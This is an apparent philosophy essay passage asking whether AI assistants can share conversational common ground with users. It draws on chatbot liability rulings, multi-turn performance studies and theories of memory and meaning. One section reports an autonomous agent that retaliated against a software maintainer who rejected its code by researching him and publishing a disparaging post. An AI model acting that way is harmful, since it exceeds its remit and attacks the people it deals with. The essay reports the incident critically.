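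Löhr says that denying that chatbots speak would leave us with no language for what they do, but Green and Michel's account of signalling may provide it. A tree frog's bright colours signal that it is toxic, and a harmless mutant with the same colours signals this falsely. Similarly, a system designed to convey the information in its sentences could falsely signal that amoxicillin is safe without asserting it. This account works less well for "I'll keep that in mind", which users take as a commitment and not just as information.

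### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a dispute similar to the one Nickel imagines over airline tickets. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and customers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied six days later.

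Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the reply. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada had negligently misled its customer and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages,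 $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. This makes little difference to the ruling, which would have been the same if the sentence had been on an ordinary web page. The ruling therefore gives the proxy view only limited support. Air Canada had to answer for the chatbot as it would for a misprinted timetable, which does not speak as the airline's proxy.

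The ruling does count against Löhr's claim that companies can't fill the gap. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and that the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. So a company can owe something to a particular hearer because of a sentence that, as far as anyone showed, no employee had chosen for that customer. But Air Canada owed compensation, and the man with the cold dinner might also want an explanation of why the oven stayed off.

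A German court has since reached a similar conclusion. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports a 12 May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against a company that provides cosmetic treatments. A chatbot on the company's website had described the two doctors who manage the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine, titles neither held. The company shut the chatbot down but didn't give a formal undertaking to stop making the claims, so the court ordered it to stop. The court held that the chatbot was part of the business and not a third party. It added that the company would have been responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data.

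The claimant was a consumer organisation, according to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm DLA Piper. The duty therefore looks more like one a company owes to the public than the directed kind that interests Löhr. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026. The court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and DLA Piper described the case as still on appeal.

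DLA Piper suggest that courts may be moving towards strict liability, under which a company is responsible for a chatbot's false statements even if it wasn't careless. The German reasoning fits that description better than the Canadian, because Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care.

California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. As DLA Piper explain, AB 316, enacted in 2025, applies to civil cases in which someone claims that an AI system harmed them. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a defence much like the one that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far other people were at fault.

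DLA Piper found no decided American case like the Canadian and German ones. People who sue AI companies over harm to their mental health mostly rely on product liability, the law on defective products. A product can be defective without anyone having asserted anything, so even if these claims succeed, they won't show that the company asserted what its chatbot wrote.

### An agent with no contact person

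The Canadian and German chatbots were on the companies' own websites, so it was obvious whom to sue. It isn't always obvious with AI agents that act across the internet. *The bot that bit back* (2026), a post from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a February 2026 case involving an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform where users give an agent a personality and goals and let it work with little supervision.

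The agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because of a new rule that every contribution must have a human contact who can take responsibility for it. The agent then gathered public information about Shambaugh and published a blog post that portrayed him as insecure and afraid of competition.

HIIG lists several people who might be responsible, including those who trained the model, those who deployed the agent and those who designed the environment it worked in. The post doesn't identify the operator who set this agent running. The rule that MJ Rathbun failed to meet required roughly what the proxy view needs, which is a person who would answer for the agent's contribution.

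Finding the operator would help Shambaugh, but it wouldn't show that the attack was the operator's statement. Setting up an agent to contribute code doesn't authorise it to insult people who turn the code down. HIIG distinguish accountability for a particular statement from accountability for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. They suggest that the latter may suit cases in which no human decided what the agent would say. Shambaugh would then have someone to complain to, even if, strictly speaking, nobody had said those things about him.

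### Being liable for a claim and sharing it

Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. The Canadian case suggests that this is slightly too strong, because Rivers found that the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot even though the airline refused to accept responsibility. But if a clinic does accept responsibility for its assistant, in law and in its own advertising, it might seem to follow that the clinic shares common ground with the user.

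Suppose a user tells a clinic's assistant, "I'm allergic to penicillin," and asks about a sore throat. A few turns later the assistant replies, "Amoxicillin is safe for you." If the user takes it and falls ill, the clinic may well owe compensation, even though nobody there has read the conversation or knows it took place.

The next morning, before the user has taken anything, a doctor from the clinic phones about an unrelated blood test. If the user asks "So is it really all right with my allergy?", the doctor won't know what "it" is, or even that the user has an allergy. The user has to explain first, as Fred did before he could suggest taking Betty to lunch. The clinic is responsible for the assistant's advice, but that doesn't make the advice common ground between the doctor and the user.

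People can also have information in common without being liable if it is wrong. The user's sister has known about the allergy for years, and when she says "Not that one" at the pharmacy counter, the user knows why. But she doesn't owe the user anything if what they took for an allergy turns out to have been a childhood rash.

Liability for misleading someone also depends on what happens after the conversation. Suppose two users have identical exchanges with the assistant. One takes amoxicillin and falls ill, while the other asks a pharmacist first and comes to no harm. On the reasoning in the Canadian case, the clinic owes damages only to the user who relied on the advice and was harmed. But any common ground must have been the same in both chats when they ended.

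The clinic's liability also covers the wrong part of the conversation. The clinic has to answer for the assistant's claim that amoxicillin is safe, which is false for this user. But the user needs the other side to build on the allergy, which the user reported, and the clinic doesn't have to compensate anyone if that report was wrong.

A defender of the proxy view can reply that common ground depends on commitment, and that the law merely adds liability when a broken commitment does damage. On Geurts's account, people can have commitments they don't know about, so the clinic could be committed to both users from the moment the assistant replied. But any such commitment would also have to be common ground, so the user would have common ground with a clinic where nobody had heard of the conversation. Geurts could accept this result, but such common ground wouldn't help the user and the doctor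 understand each other on the phone.

A better reply is based on how organisations work. A customer who tells a bank clerk her new address has told the bank, even though its directors never hear about it. If her next statement goes to the old house, she can complain, "But I told you." She could say the same if she had typed the address into a form on the bank's website, though nobody would think that the form itself now shared the information with her. Similarly, a user who tells the clinic's assistant about an allergy has told the clinic. If the clinic has authorised the assistant to take medical histories, the assistant's "Noted" is the clinic's reply.

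This works well if the information reaches the people or systems that need it. Suppose the assistant adds the allergy to the user's medical record, the user knows it does, and the doctor reads the record before phoning. The doctor can then say "Amoxicillin is out, then" and expect the user to understand. If the allergy is recorded only in the chat, the clinic is just as liable for the bad advice, but the doctor can't say this.

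Even when the reply succeeds, it makes the clinic the party to common ground, while the assistant plays the same role as the web form. The reply is also much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. The developer may store the conversation, but it has no doctor who will read about the allergy before phoning. Users don't usually think they are confiding in the developer's staff, and most would be alarmed if an employee phoned the next day to ask about the sore throat.

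## Memory, and which thing is the party

If a user mentions an allergy to a general-purpose assistant and it becomes common ground, the other party must be something in the assistant itself. That party must last longer than one sentence, or later sentences could not build on what was shared. We therefore need to know how well assistants remember a conversation, how long a party has to last, and which part of an assistant could last that long.

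### When the start of a conversation drops out

Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe several problems that arise when a conversation outgrows the context window. If the user's sentence saying that John was going to the store has dropped out, a later "he" has nothing to refer to. If a long discussion of climate change has dropped out, a question about carbon emissions may get a generic answer.

They also worry about diachronic consistency, which requires a speaker to stay consistent over time and be seen to do so. An assistant helping someone fix a computer might recommend one solution and then, once that advice has left its context window, recommend a conflicting one. A person who had changed her mind would normally say so, and both parties could then revise their common ground. The assistant can't do this, because nothing in its input shows that its advice has changed.

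The loss is also one-sided. The user can scroll up and read the whole conversation and may reasonably assume the assistant still has it too. On Lewis's account, the user has reason to believe that the remark about penicillin is still available to both of them, even though the assistant can no longer access it.

A model with a summary, a longer window or a memory store could still overlook the allergy. If the user mentioned penicillin while planning a holiday, a summary of the holiday plans could easily omit it. A longer window would keep the remark, but, as Sterken and Kirkpatrick point out, the model would still need a way to pick out the important sentences. A note in a memory store helps only if the software finds it when the user asks for "something for a chest infection" without mentioning penicillin or allergies.

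Remembering more can also cause trouble. Sterken and Kirkpatrick borrow the term "context collapse" from research on broadcasting and social media, where it describes separate audiences merging into one. For example, the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television began carrying his speeches to both. Something similar happens when a user asks about a software bug and later about a bill, and the assistant answers the second question with troubleshooting steps. Sterken and Kirkpatrick conclude that developers face a dilemma, since an assistant that remembers too little loses track of the conversation and one that remembers too much mixes separate contexts.

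The dilemma seems to depend less on how much the assistant remembers than on how it organises its memory. A family doctor can remember a great deal about a mother and her daughter without attributing the mother's allergies to the daughter, because she remembers whose they are. Suppose the mother asks an assistant about her daughter's ear infection, and it rules out amoxicillin because of the mother's own allergy. The assistant's note needs to record that the allergy is the mother's, and deleting the note would be a poor solution. Sterken and Kirkpatrick themselves call for more structure as well as a better balance, though they are inclined to think that the limits of present systems are insurmountable in principle.

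### When nothing has dropped out

Keeping the whole conversation in the window doesn't ensure that the model uses it well. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, and split each into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will need to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one at a time.

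Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39 per cent lower than when the model received the complete instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message did 95.1 per cent as well as with the original, so splitting the instructions hadn't lost much information.

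Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. Scores near the top of the range fell by only 16 per cent when the task was spread over several turns, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. So the models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the problem.

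One reason is that models answer too soon. A model told only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 may answer three hours. If the user then adds that eight melt each hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour, and the model should change its answer to five hours. But Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, and wrote long replies full of assumptions that they could later confuse with the user's requirements.

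Repeating what the user had said helped only partly. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

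The last row differs from the second only in the conversation that came before the final message. In both rows, the final message contained all the pieces, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of drop in newer models. Spreading a task over several turns lowered scores out of 100 by 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest when given complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so a model's performance on single questions is a poor guide to how well it handles conversation.

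They then replayed 2,973 of the conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and leaving the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Removing the model's replies helped a lot when the task was to call software tools and hurt when it was to write code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful to build on.

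Some of these reversals are probably chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential changes to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. The replays also can't show how a user would have responded to a terser assistant. But replacing the replies with filler of the same length had almost exactly the same effect as replacing them with one word, so shortening the conversation doesn't explain the result, and what the model had said earlier did affect what it did later.

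This resembles a failure that Chen and colleagues found in agents that carried out arrangements the user had never accepted. In both cases, the model treats its own suggestion as something the parties have agreed on. If the assistant guesses early on that a user wants an antibiotic for a sore throat, it may still rely on that guess after the user has described an infected cut. The transcript contains everything needed to correct the guess, which is further evidence that sharing a transcript isn't the same as sharing common ground.

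Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than from a lack of ability. The results of *Found in Conversation* (2026) fit this. Its method trains a model to wait until it has enough information, then answer as it would have if it had received everything at once. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on tasks spread over several turns rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. It rose almost as much, to 70.1 per cent, when the model itself had written the examples of waiting. So next-token prediction doesn't force a model to keep its first guess, and developers seem able to train away at least some of the limits that worry Sterken and Kirkpatrick.

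Medical conversations show a similar drop. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 238 threads of questions from real patients and scored the models' answers out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, and Claude Haiku fell by 25 points from 72.3. Follow-up questions may be harder, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the drop is due to the earlier conversation. Still, a patient who judged Claude Haiku by its first answer would have trusted the later ones too much.

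### From one day to the next

Remembering something from an earlier conversation also involves remembering where it came from. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal agents can use evidence from a user's history as the state of the current conversation changes. GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly in all three states. It scored 94.0 per cent on the benchmark's measure of retention, and Claude-4.5-Haiku scored 73.9 per cent. As the conversation changed, Claude-4.5-Haiku's failures increasingly came from confusing where information came from rather than from declining to answer.

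Confusing sources is a serious mistake for common ground. When an assistant declines to answer, it prompts the user to repeat the allergy. An assistant that confuses its sources may instead attribute the allergy to the wrong person, or treat something it read in a leaflet as something the user told it. It would then have the information but be wrong about whom it shares that information with.

Users may assume that they are resuming an acquaintance. Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025), in *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, asked 32 Hungarian university students to chat in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days. The average conversation grew from 30 turns on the first day to 37 on the second and 39 on the third. Nine students opened the second day's chat by referring to their earlier conversation, and eight did so on the third day. One wrote "Hi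 again, how's nursing school?" because the bot had said it was studying to be a nurse.

These students were building on what they took to be common ground, but the bot often failed to build on it too, even within one conversation. It told one student that it disliked snakes, then that it kept several as pets, then that it wasn't a fan of them. Another student had just mentioned having a cat when the bot asked whether they had any pets. "We have already covered this," the student replied. Dombi and colleagues noticed that students often left without saying goodbye after such failures, and tended to take longer over their goodbyes when the conversation had gone smoothly.

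BlenderBot is much weaker than current assistants, so its lapses are weak evidence about them. The students' behaviour is more informative, though without a comparison group it's hard to know why the conversations grew longer. The bot told one student on the first day that it was training as a nurse and on the second that it had been playing a lot of *Call of Duty*. The student answered, "Oh wow I didn't know you play Call of Duty," accommodating the news as one would a surprising fact about a friend. The student treated the two days' remarks as facts about one individual, whether or not any part of the system connected them.

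### How much memory a party needs

Common ground doesn't always require a long memory. Two strangers who share a taxi to the airport can agree to split the fare and work out whose flight leaves first, even if neither remembers the other the next day. An assistant that loses everything when the user closes the chat could still have been a party while the chat lasted, if it meets the other requirements. It needs to remember for as long as the parties' purpose requires. That may be ten minutes for a question about today's sore throat, but an assistant that says "I'll keep that in mind" sets no such limit on how long it will remember.

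A useful comparison is a man with amnesia who can follow a conversation but remembers nothing of it the next morning. Over lunch his sister tells him that she has become allergic to nuts, and when the desserts arrive, he says, "Not the brownie for you, then." The allergy is common ground between them. If he offers her a brownie the next day, she'll conclude that he has forgotten, but she has no reason to think that she was talking to nobody at lunch.

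Suppose he also keeps a notebook, writes "My sister told me on Tuesday that she is allergic to nuts", and reads it before she visits. If she knows about the notebook, she can say "You know I can't eat that" and expect him to understand. If she doesn't know, he may still avoid serving nuts, but she can't count on it. He also has to record whose allergy it is and how he learned of it, because "nuts!" alone would be of little use to either of them.

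An assistant's memory store could serve the same role as the notebook, under the same conditions. The software must save the remark about penicillin, connect it with the right person and retrieve it at the right time, and the user must have reason to expect it to do so. Memories that a user has asked the system to save meet these conditions better than details a background process picks out, because the user at least knows about the request. Sterken and Kirkpatrick recommend letting users ask a system what it takes the current context to be. A user who checks and finds the allergy there is in much the same position as a sister who has seen the notebook.

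The comparison fails when there is no notebook. The man's sister can still say that he is the person she had lunch with, because the same man is in front of her, with the same habits and affections. A user who opens a new chat with memory switched off finds the same model and persona, but so does every other user, and nothing there comes from this user's own history. A person can forget a conversation without becoming someone else, but it isn't clear what the difference between the two would be for an assistant.

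### The model and the machines

The trained model lasts longest, but only because conversations don't change it. If the model were the party, the user's allergy would be common ground with something that is talking to many other people at the same time, some of whom have said they have no allergies. The model can't accept all these claims as facts about "the user". We can keep the claims apart only by referring to the separate conversations. The model alone therefore can't meet the partner test, which requires the right states towards this particular person.

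The machine running the model is an even worse candidate. Developers run their models on many servers, so one machine may produce "Noted, I'll keep that in mind" and another the next reply. The second reply can build on the first just as well, because the software sends the transcript to whichever machine produces it. Whatever carries the common ground therefore doesn't depend on which machine is used.

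### The conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to threads of memory based on conversations. He calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, leaving open whether they have minds in the full sense.

Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have had a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. The person at the office knows nothing about the person who goes home in the evening, although they share a body. Similarly, two conversations with memory switched off can share a model, but what the user says about penicillin in one is not available in the other.

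The thread fits common ground well because it contains only what this user and the assistant have said to each other. But threads can split. Suppose the user mentions a penicillin allergy, then edits an earlier message and continues from there without mentioning it. There are now two threads with the same beginning, and only one contains the allergy. If each thread is a party, the user has gained a second partner by editing a message. That is odd, but it fits the fact that the assistant can rule out amoxicillin only in the thread that mentions the allergy.

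It is also unclear how a memory store affects the number of threads. If the software copies a note about penicillin into a new conversation, one could say that the old thread has continued, or that a new entity has read a note about the user. By analogy with the notebook, the first answer seems reasonable when the note preserves enough of what happened, including who said what. A bare entry such as "penicillin allergy" looks more like a referral letter from one doctor to another. The second doctor can act on the letter, and the allergy can be common ground between that doctor and the patient if the patient knows about the letter, but the promise to keep the allergy in mind was made by the first doctor.

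Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of these systems and largely sidestepping phenomenology, or what experience is like from the inside. We need the mechanics to explain what carries the allergy from one turn to the next. The criticism would matter more if common ground required belief and belief required consciousness, because a thread might then carry everything the user had said without being a party to common ground.

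### The persona

Most users would probably say they are talking to the persona, since that is who says "I". A persona can keep its name and manner through many conversations, and even after the developer replaces the model behind it. But one persona talks to many users, so it has the same problem as the model. If "Claude" refers to the character in general, Claude doesn't have this user's allergy in mind, and if it refers to the character in this user's conversation, Claude lasts no longer than the thread.

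A persona is also easy to change. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes how developers made confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of one programming assistant with minor changes to its opening instructions. If a developer made an assistant more cheerful overnight, a user would still expect it to remember the remark about penicillin. An assistant that kept the same persona the next day but had no access to the remark would be no use as a partner. So keeping the persona is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the common ground.

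### The assistant as a whole

The last candidate is the whole deployed service, which lasts from week to week and can keep each user's information separate. Here is what each candidate has a week later, when the user starts a new chat and asks about the antibiotic.

| Candidate | Memory off | Memory on, and the software retrieves the note |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Same parameters, no trace of the allergy | Same parameters, with the allergy as new input |
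| Original conversation | Has the allergy, but the user isn't talking to it | The same, unless the note makes the new chat a continuation of it |
| Persona | Same name and manner, no access to the allergy | Can mention the allergy because the note is in the input |
| Whole service | May still store the old chat, but doesn't use it | Has the allergy and uses it in its advice |

With memory off, none of the candidate parties both has the information about the allergy and gives the advice. The old transcript may still be stored, but if nothing consults it, it is like a notebook that the man with amnesia never opens. Reopening the original chat would avoid the problem, as long as the remark about the allergy is still in the context window.

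With memory on, the best candidate for the party is the combination of one user's conversations, the notes that link them, and whichever model and machines are running them at the time. This combination is narrower than the whole service. It has the relevant information about that user and can use it in a reply. It survives a change of model or persona, and it extends only as far as the links between conversations. It is close to Chalmers's thread, extended by the memory store.

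Some philosophers doubt that anything on the list persists in the way users imagine. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Jonathan Birch holds that language models can't be persisting interlocutors, and that the illusion that they are will lead millions of users to think AI systems are conscious. The post disputes the first claim. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* accepts that there is an illusion but argues that people can resist it. Most of the students who chatted with BlenderBot didn't greet it as an old acquaintance on the second day, which slightly supports this view.

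Even if Birch is right about companions, the question about common ground remains open. Suppose a patient tells a nurse that she is allergic to penicillin, the nurse writes it in the notes, and a different nurse takes over that night. The patient would be mistaken to think that one person had been with her all day. But if she knows that each nurse reads the notes, she can say "Remember, no penicillin" to the night nurse and expect her to understand. An assistant could have this kind of continuity even if no single subject persists behind its replies. However, each nurse can be a party to common ground in her own right, and it is still disputed whether an assistant can be.

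Continuity also doesn't guarantee that whatever made a promise can answer for breaking it. The user might return with memory switched off, be offered amoxicillin and write, "You said you'd keep that in mind." The conversation containing that promise is over, and the new one has no record of it. The company can still receive a complaint, but it may never have known about the allergy.

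## Sharing common ground and simulating it

One user's conversations with a model, and the notes that link them, may last long enough to be a party to common ground, but they may only produce what a party would say, without sharing any common ground. Worden (2026) holds in *AI and World Models* that people can't converse without a common ground and that all large language models "just appear to have one".

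On Worden's account, each person in a conversation has an inner model of their situation, including facts about the other person's mind. The model ranks its facts by prominence. If A says "He will come" and B answers "We will set off then", A understands "then" because the first remark made the time of his arrival the most prominent time. Speaker and listener update their models in the same way and stop to repair any mismatch they notice.

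Worden's argument against language models has four steps:

1. Common ground consists of facts, which stay stable unless there is a reason to change them.
2. It is part of each speaker's world model, which covers physical things, society and other minds.
3. Language models have only patterns of words, and no world model.
4. So language models have no common ground.

He gives two reasons why language models appear to have common ground. They learned from conversations between people who did have it, and people instinctively attribute a mind to anything that can converse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the second tendency the intentional stance.

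### Facts and patterns of words

Worden's argument depends almost entirely on its third step, and Worden cites no experiment that supports it. "Only patterns of words" could mean that a model learned its patterns from words, or that its patterns are about nothing except words. Training on text guarantees only the first. Someone who has never left Peru can learn from books that Latvia is a country, and that knowledge is about Latvia, not sentences. Researchers using probes have also found patterns inside models that separate true statements from false ones, which is some evidence against Worden, though these patterns often failed on new data.

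Worden quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable representations of things in "some slice of the world". By that definition, an assistant needs a stable record only of what the conversation is about. Some evidence supports Worden, since the models that Laban and colleagues tested often failed to keep up with their users because they kept relying on early guesses after the user had supplied more facts. But training one model to wait for the facts removed much of the problem, so the instability doesn't seem inherent to language models.

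Worden's own example is chess. He says a language model can recite the rules but can't complete a game without breaking them, because the model and its opponent don't share the understanding that moves must be legal. He cites no test of this either, and illegal moves would be weak evidence of missing common ground anyway, because a child who moves her knight like a bishop can still share with her father the understanding that they are playing chess and that each is trying to win.

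Worden also blames hallucinations on missing common ground. But common ground can include falsehoods, as it did when Bob let Alice's remark about the martini pass. If an assistant invents a side effect of penicillin and the user believes it, the two may build on the invention together. Worden suggests more specifically that the model lacks the shared expectation that both parties will tell the truth.

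His explanations of why models appear to have common ground don't show that they lack it. Children also learn to converse from people who have common ground, though they learn by taking part in conversations rather than from records of other people's. The intentional stance would give a user the impression that the assistant shares something whether or not it does, so the impression isn't reliable evidence either way.

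Worden wants developers to put a separate common ground module between the user and the model. He thinks they must build it with conventional software, because nobody could prove that a neural network keeps its facts stable or can reflect on them. Nobody can prove this about a human brain from its connections either, and people do both well enough. The proposal also conflicts with his argument that models have no beliefs because only digital electronics goes on inside the computer, since the same is true of a computer running his module.

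### When simulating something amounts to doing it

A computer that simulates multiplying 7 by 8 actually multiplies them, because calculation consists of getting from some numbers to others by a suitable procedure, and anything that follows the procedure is calculating. But a computer that simulates a storm doesn't produce one, because a storm consists of wind and water, which a program can only represent.

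Producing the right outputs isn't always enough, even for calculation. Worden imagines a multiplier that looks up every answer in a huge table of unknown origin. It might pass 120 tests and fail the next one. An assistant like this table would handle conversations resembling its training text and fail when its user did something new. Suppose a user says, "I'll call my penicillin allergy the Tuesday problem", and later asks whether the Tuesday problem rules out amoxicillin. The assistant is unlikely to have seen that phrase used with that meaning, so if it answers correctly and explains why, it has probably used what the user said.

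If common ground is mutual belief, whether simulating it amounts to sharing it depends on what belief is. On a functional or dispositional account, a thorough enough simulation of a believer is a believer. If belief requires consciousness, a simulation could match a believer in every other respect but lack consciousness, and so have no beliefs.

Acceptance is closer to calculation, in that simulating it can amount to doing it. Accepting a claim only means treating it as true for a purpose, so someone who pretends to accept it throughout a conversation, while able to reject it, has accepted it for that conversation. But Stalnaker also requires the parties to have beliefs about what they all accept, which again raises the question of whether simulating a belief amounts to having it.

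Whether a perfect imitation of a promise binds the one making it depends on how the people involved take it and on whether the one making it can owe anything. Two actors who exchange wedding vows on stage go home unmarried because everyone treats the ceremony as part of the play. An insincere promise, however, does bind the person who makes it. Users often take an assistant's "I'll keep that in mind" seriously, so it isn't quite like a line in a play, but it remains doubtful that the assistant can owe them anything.

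### Who is pretending?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds's account of language models centers on a comparison with actors. On their view, when an assistant says "I'll keep that in mind", the system is playing a character who says so. People can then talk about what the character knows or wants without claiming that the model itself knows or wants anything.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A basic chat system doesn't pick an object, and makes each answer consistent with its earlier answers. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the system names something that fits, and it may name something else if the user regenerates the reply. Developers can easily prevent this, for example by having the system record an object in code at the start.

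Between two people, it would be common ground that one of them had an object in mind. The user of the basic system also assumes there is an object, but there isn't one, even though every answer is consistent. The penicillin allergy is different because the user stated it, so it is in the transcript and can constrain every later reply. The role-play view therefore casts most doubt on what the character implies about its own hidden states, and least on what the parties have said openly.

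People can also share common ground inside a pretence. Two children who pretend the carpet is lava can warn each other not to step on it, while both know that it is a carpet. A child playing with a doll has no one to share the pretence with. Shanahan and colleagues don't suppose that there is a human-like performer behind the assistant's character, although the word "role-play" may suggest that the assistant is like another child.

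Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe to chatbots. In this theory, a prop is an object that helps determine what players should imagine. Its maker's intentions don't matter, so an actor could use a banana as the knife that stabs Caesar. For Mallory, a chatbot's text is a prop and the chatbot is a fictional character. He compares the program to a doll, which doesn't intend to present itself as a baby. On his account, the program likewise doesn't intend to present itself as the character, so only the user is pretending.

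Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. As a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, it mostly repeated what people typed and asked simple questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such programs could induce delusions in quite normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like someone who cries at a play. If she had believed she had met a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

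People can learn from make-believe too. If someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, listeners imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people use calculators similarly, by pretending that the machine answers their questions. They get true answers because the marks on the display reliably match what a correct calculation would give. An assistant's answers can inform its user in the same way if the system is reliable on the subject.

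But a user can learn from an assistant without sharing common ground with it. Mallory mentions Merel Semeijn's idea that people keep a separate "workspace" for each fiction and can export claims from it into their official common ground. If a user tells a friend, "Siri says that the film is on at eight", the two can add the time to their common ground without believing that Siri said anything. A user alone with an assistant can add the time to their own beliefs, but if Mallory is right, they have nobody there to share it with. They can't export "I'll keep that in mind" in this way, because a character made that promise within the fiction. Outside the fiction, the user can only check what the system has stored.

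But an assistant may be able to do more than a doll. Suppose a user and an assistant are writing a story whose narrator is allergic to penicillin, and the user then asks what to take for their own sore throat. A partner in the pretence wouldn't assume that the user shares the narrator's allergy. An assistant that reliably did the same would be tracking which claims belong to the game, as the children do with the lava.

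Even that might not amount to pretending, because pretending seems to require belief. The children can pretend that the carpet is lava only because they know that it isn't. If an assistant has no beliefs, it can't pretend to share common ground with its user, although the user can pretend that they share it. If it can pretend, it already has some of the states that mentalists require of a party, so a sceptic who says that an assistant is "only pretending" unintentionally concedes that it has those states.

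Mallory argues that users must be either deluded or playing make-believe, and that make-believe is more plausible than mass delusion. But he assumes that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless. If they have their ordinary meanings, a user can read them without pretending or being deluded.

### Whether the assistant's words mean anything

A remark can propose an addition to common ground only if it has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an assistant's remarks have none. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

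To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would say that Sita's statement was false. If so, it was about the animal, and they conclude that her intention made it about the animal. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to pick out a particular set of conventions. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

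Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model has no such concepts, because it learns only which tokens tend to go together. The same kind of network could process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and it could not distinguish one kind of data from another. On their view, readers have to supply the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words, and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". If they are right, a user who accepts the assistant's claim that amoxicillin is a penicillin is accepting a proposal that the user supplied.

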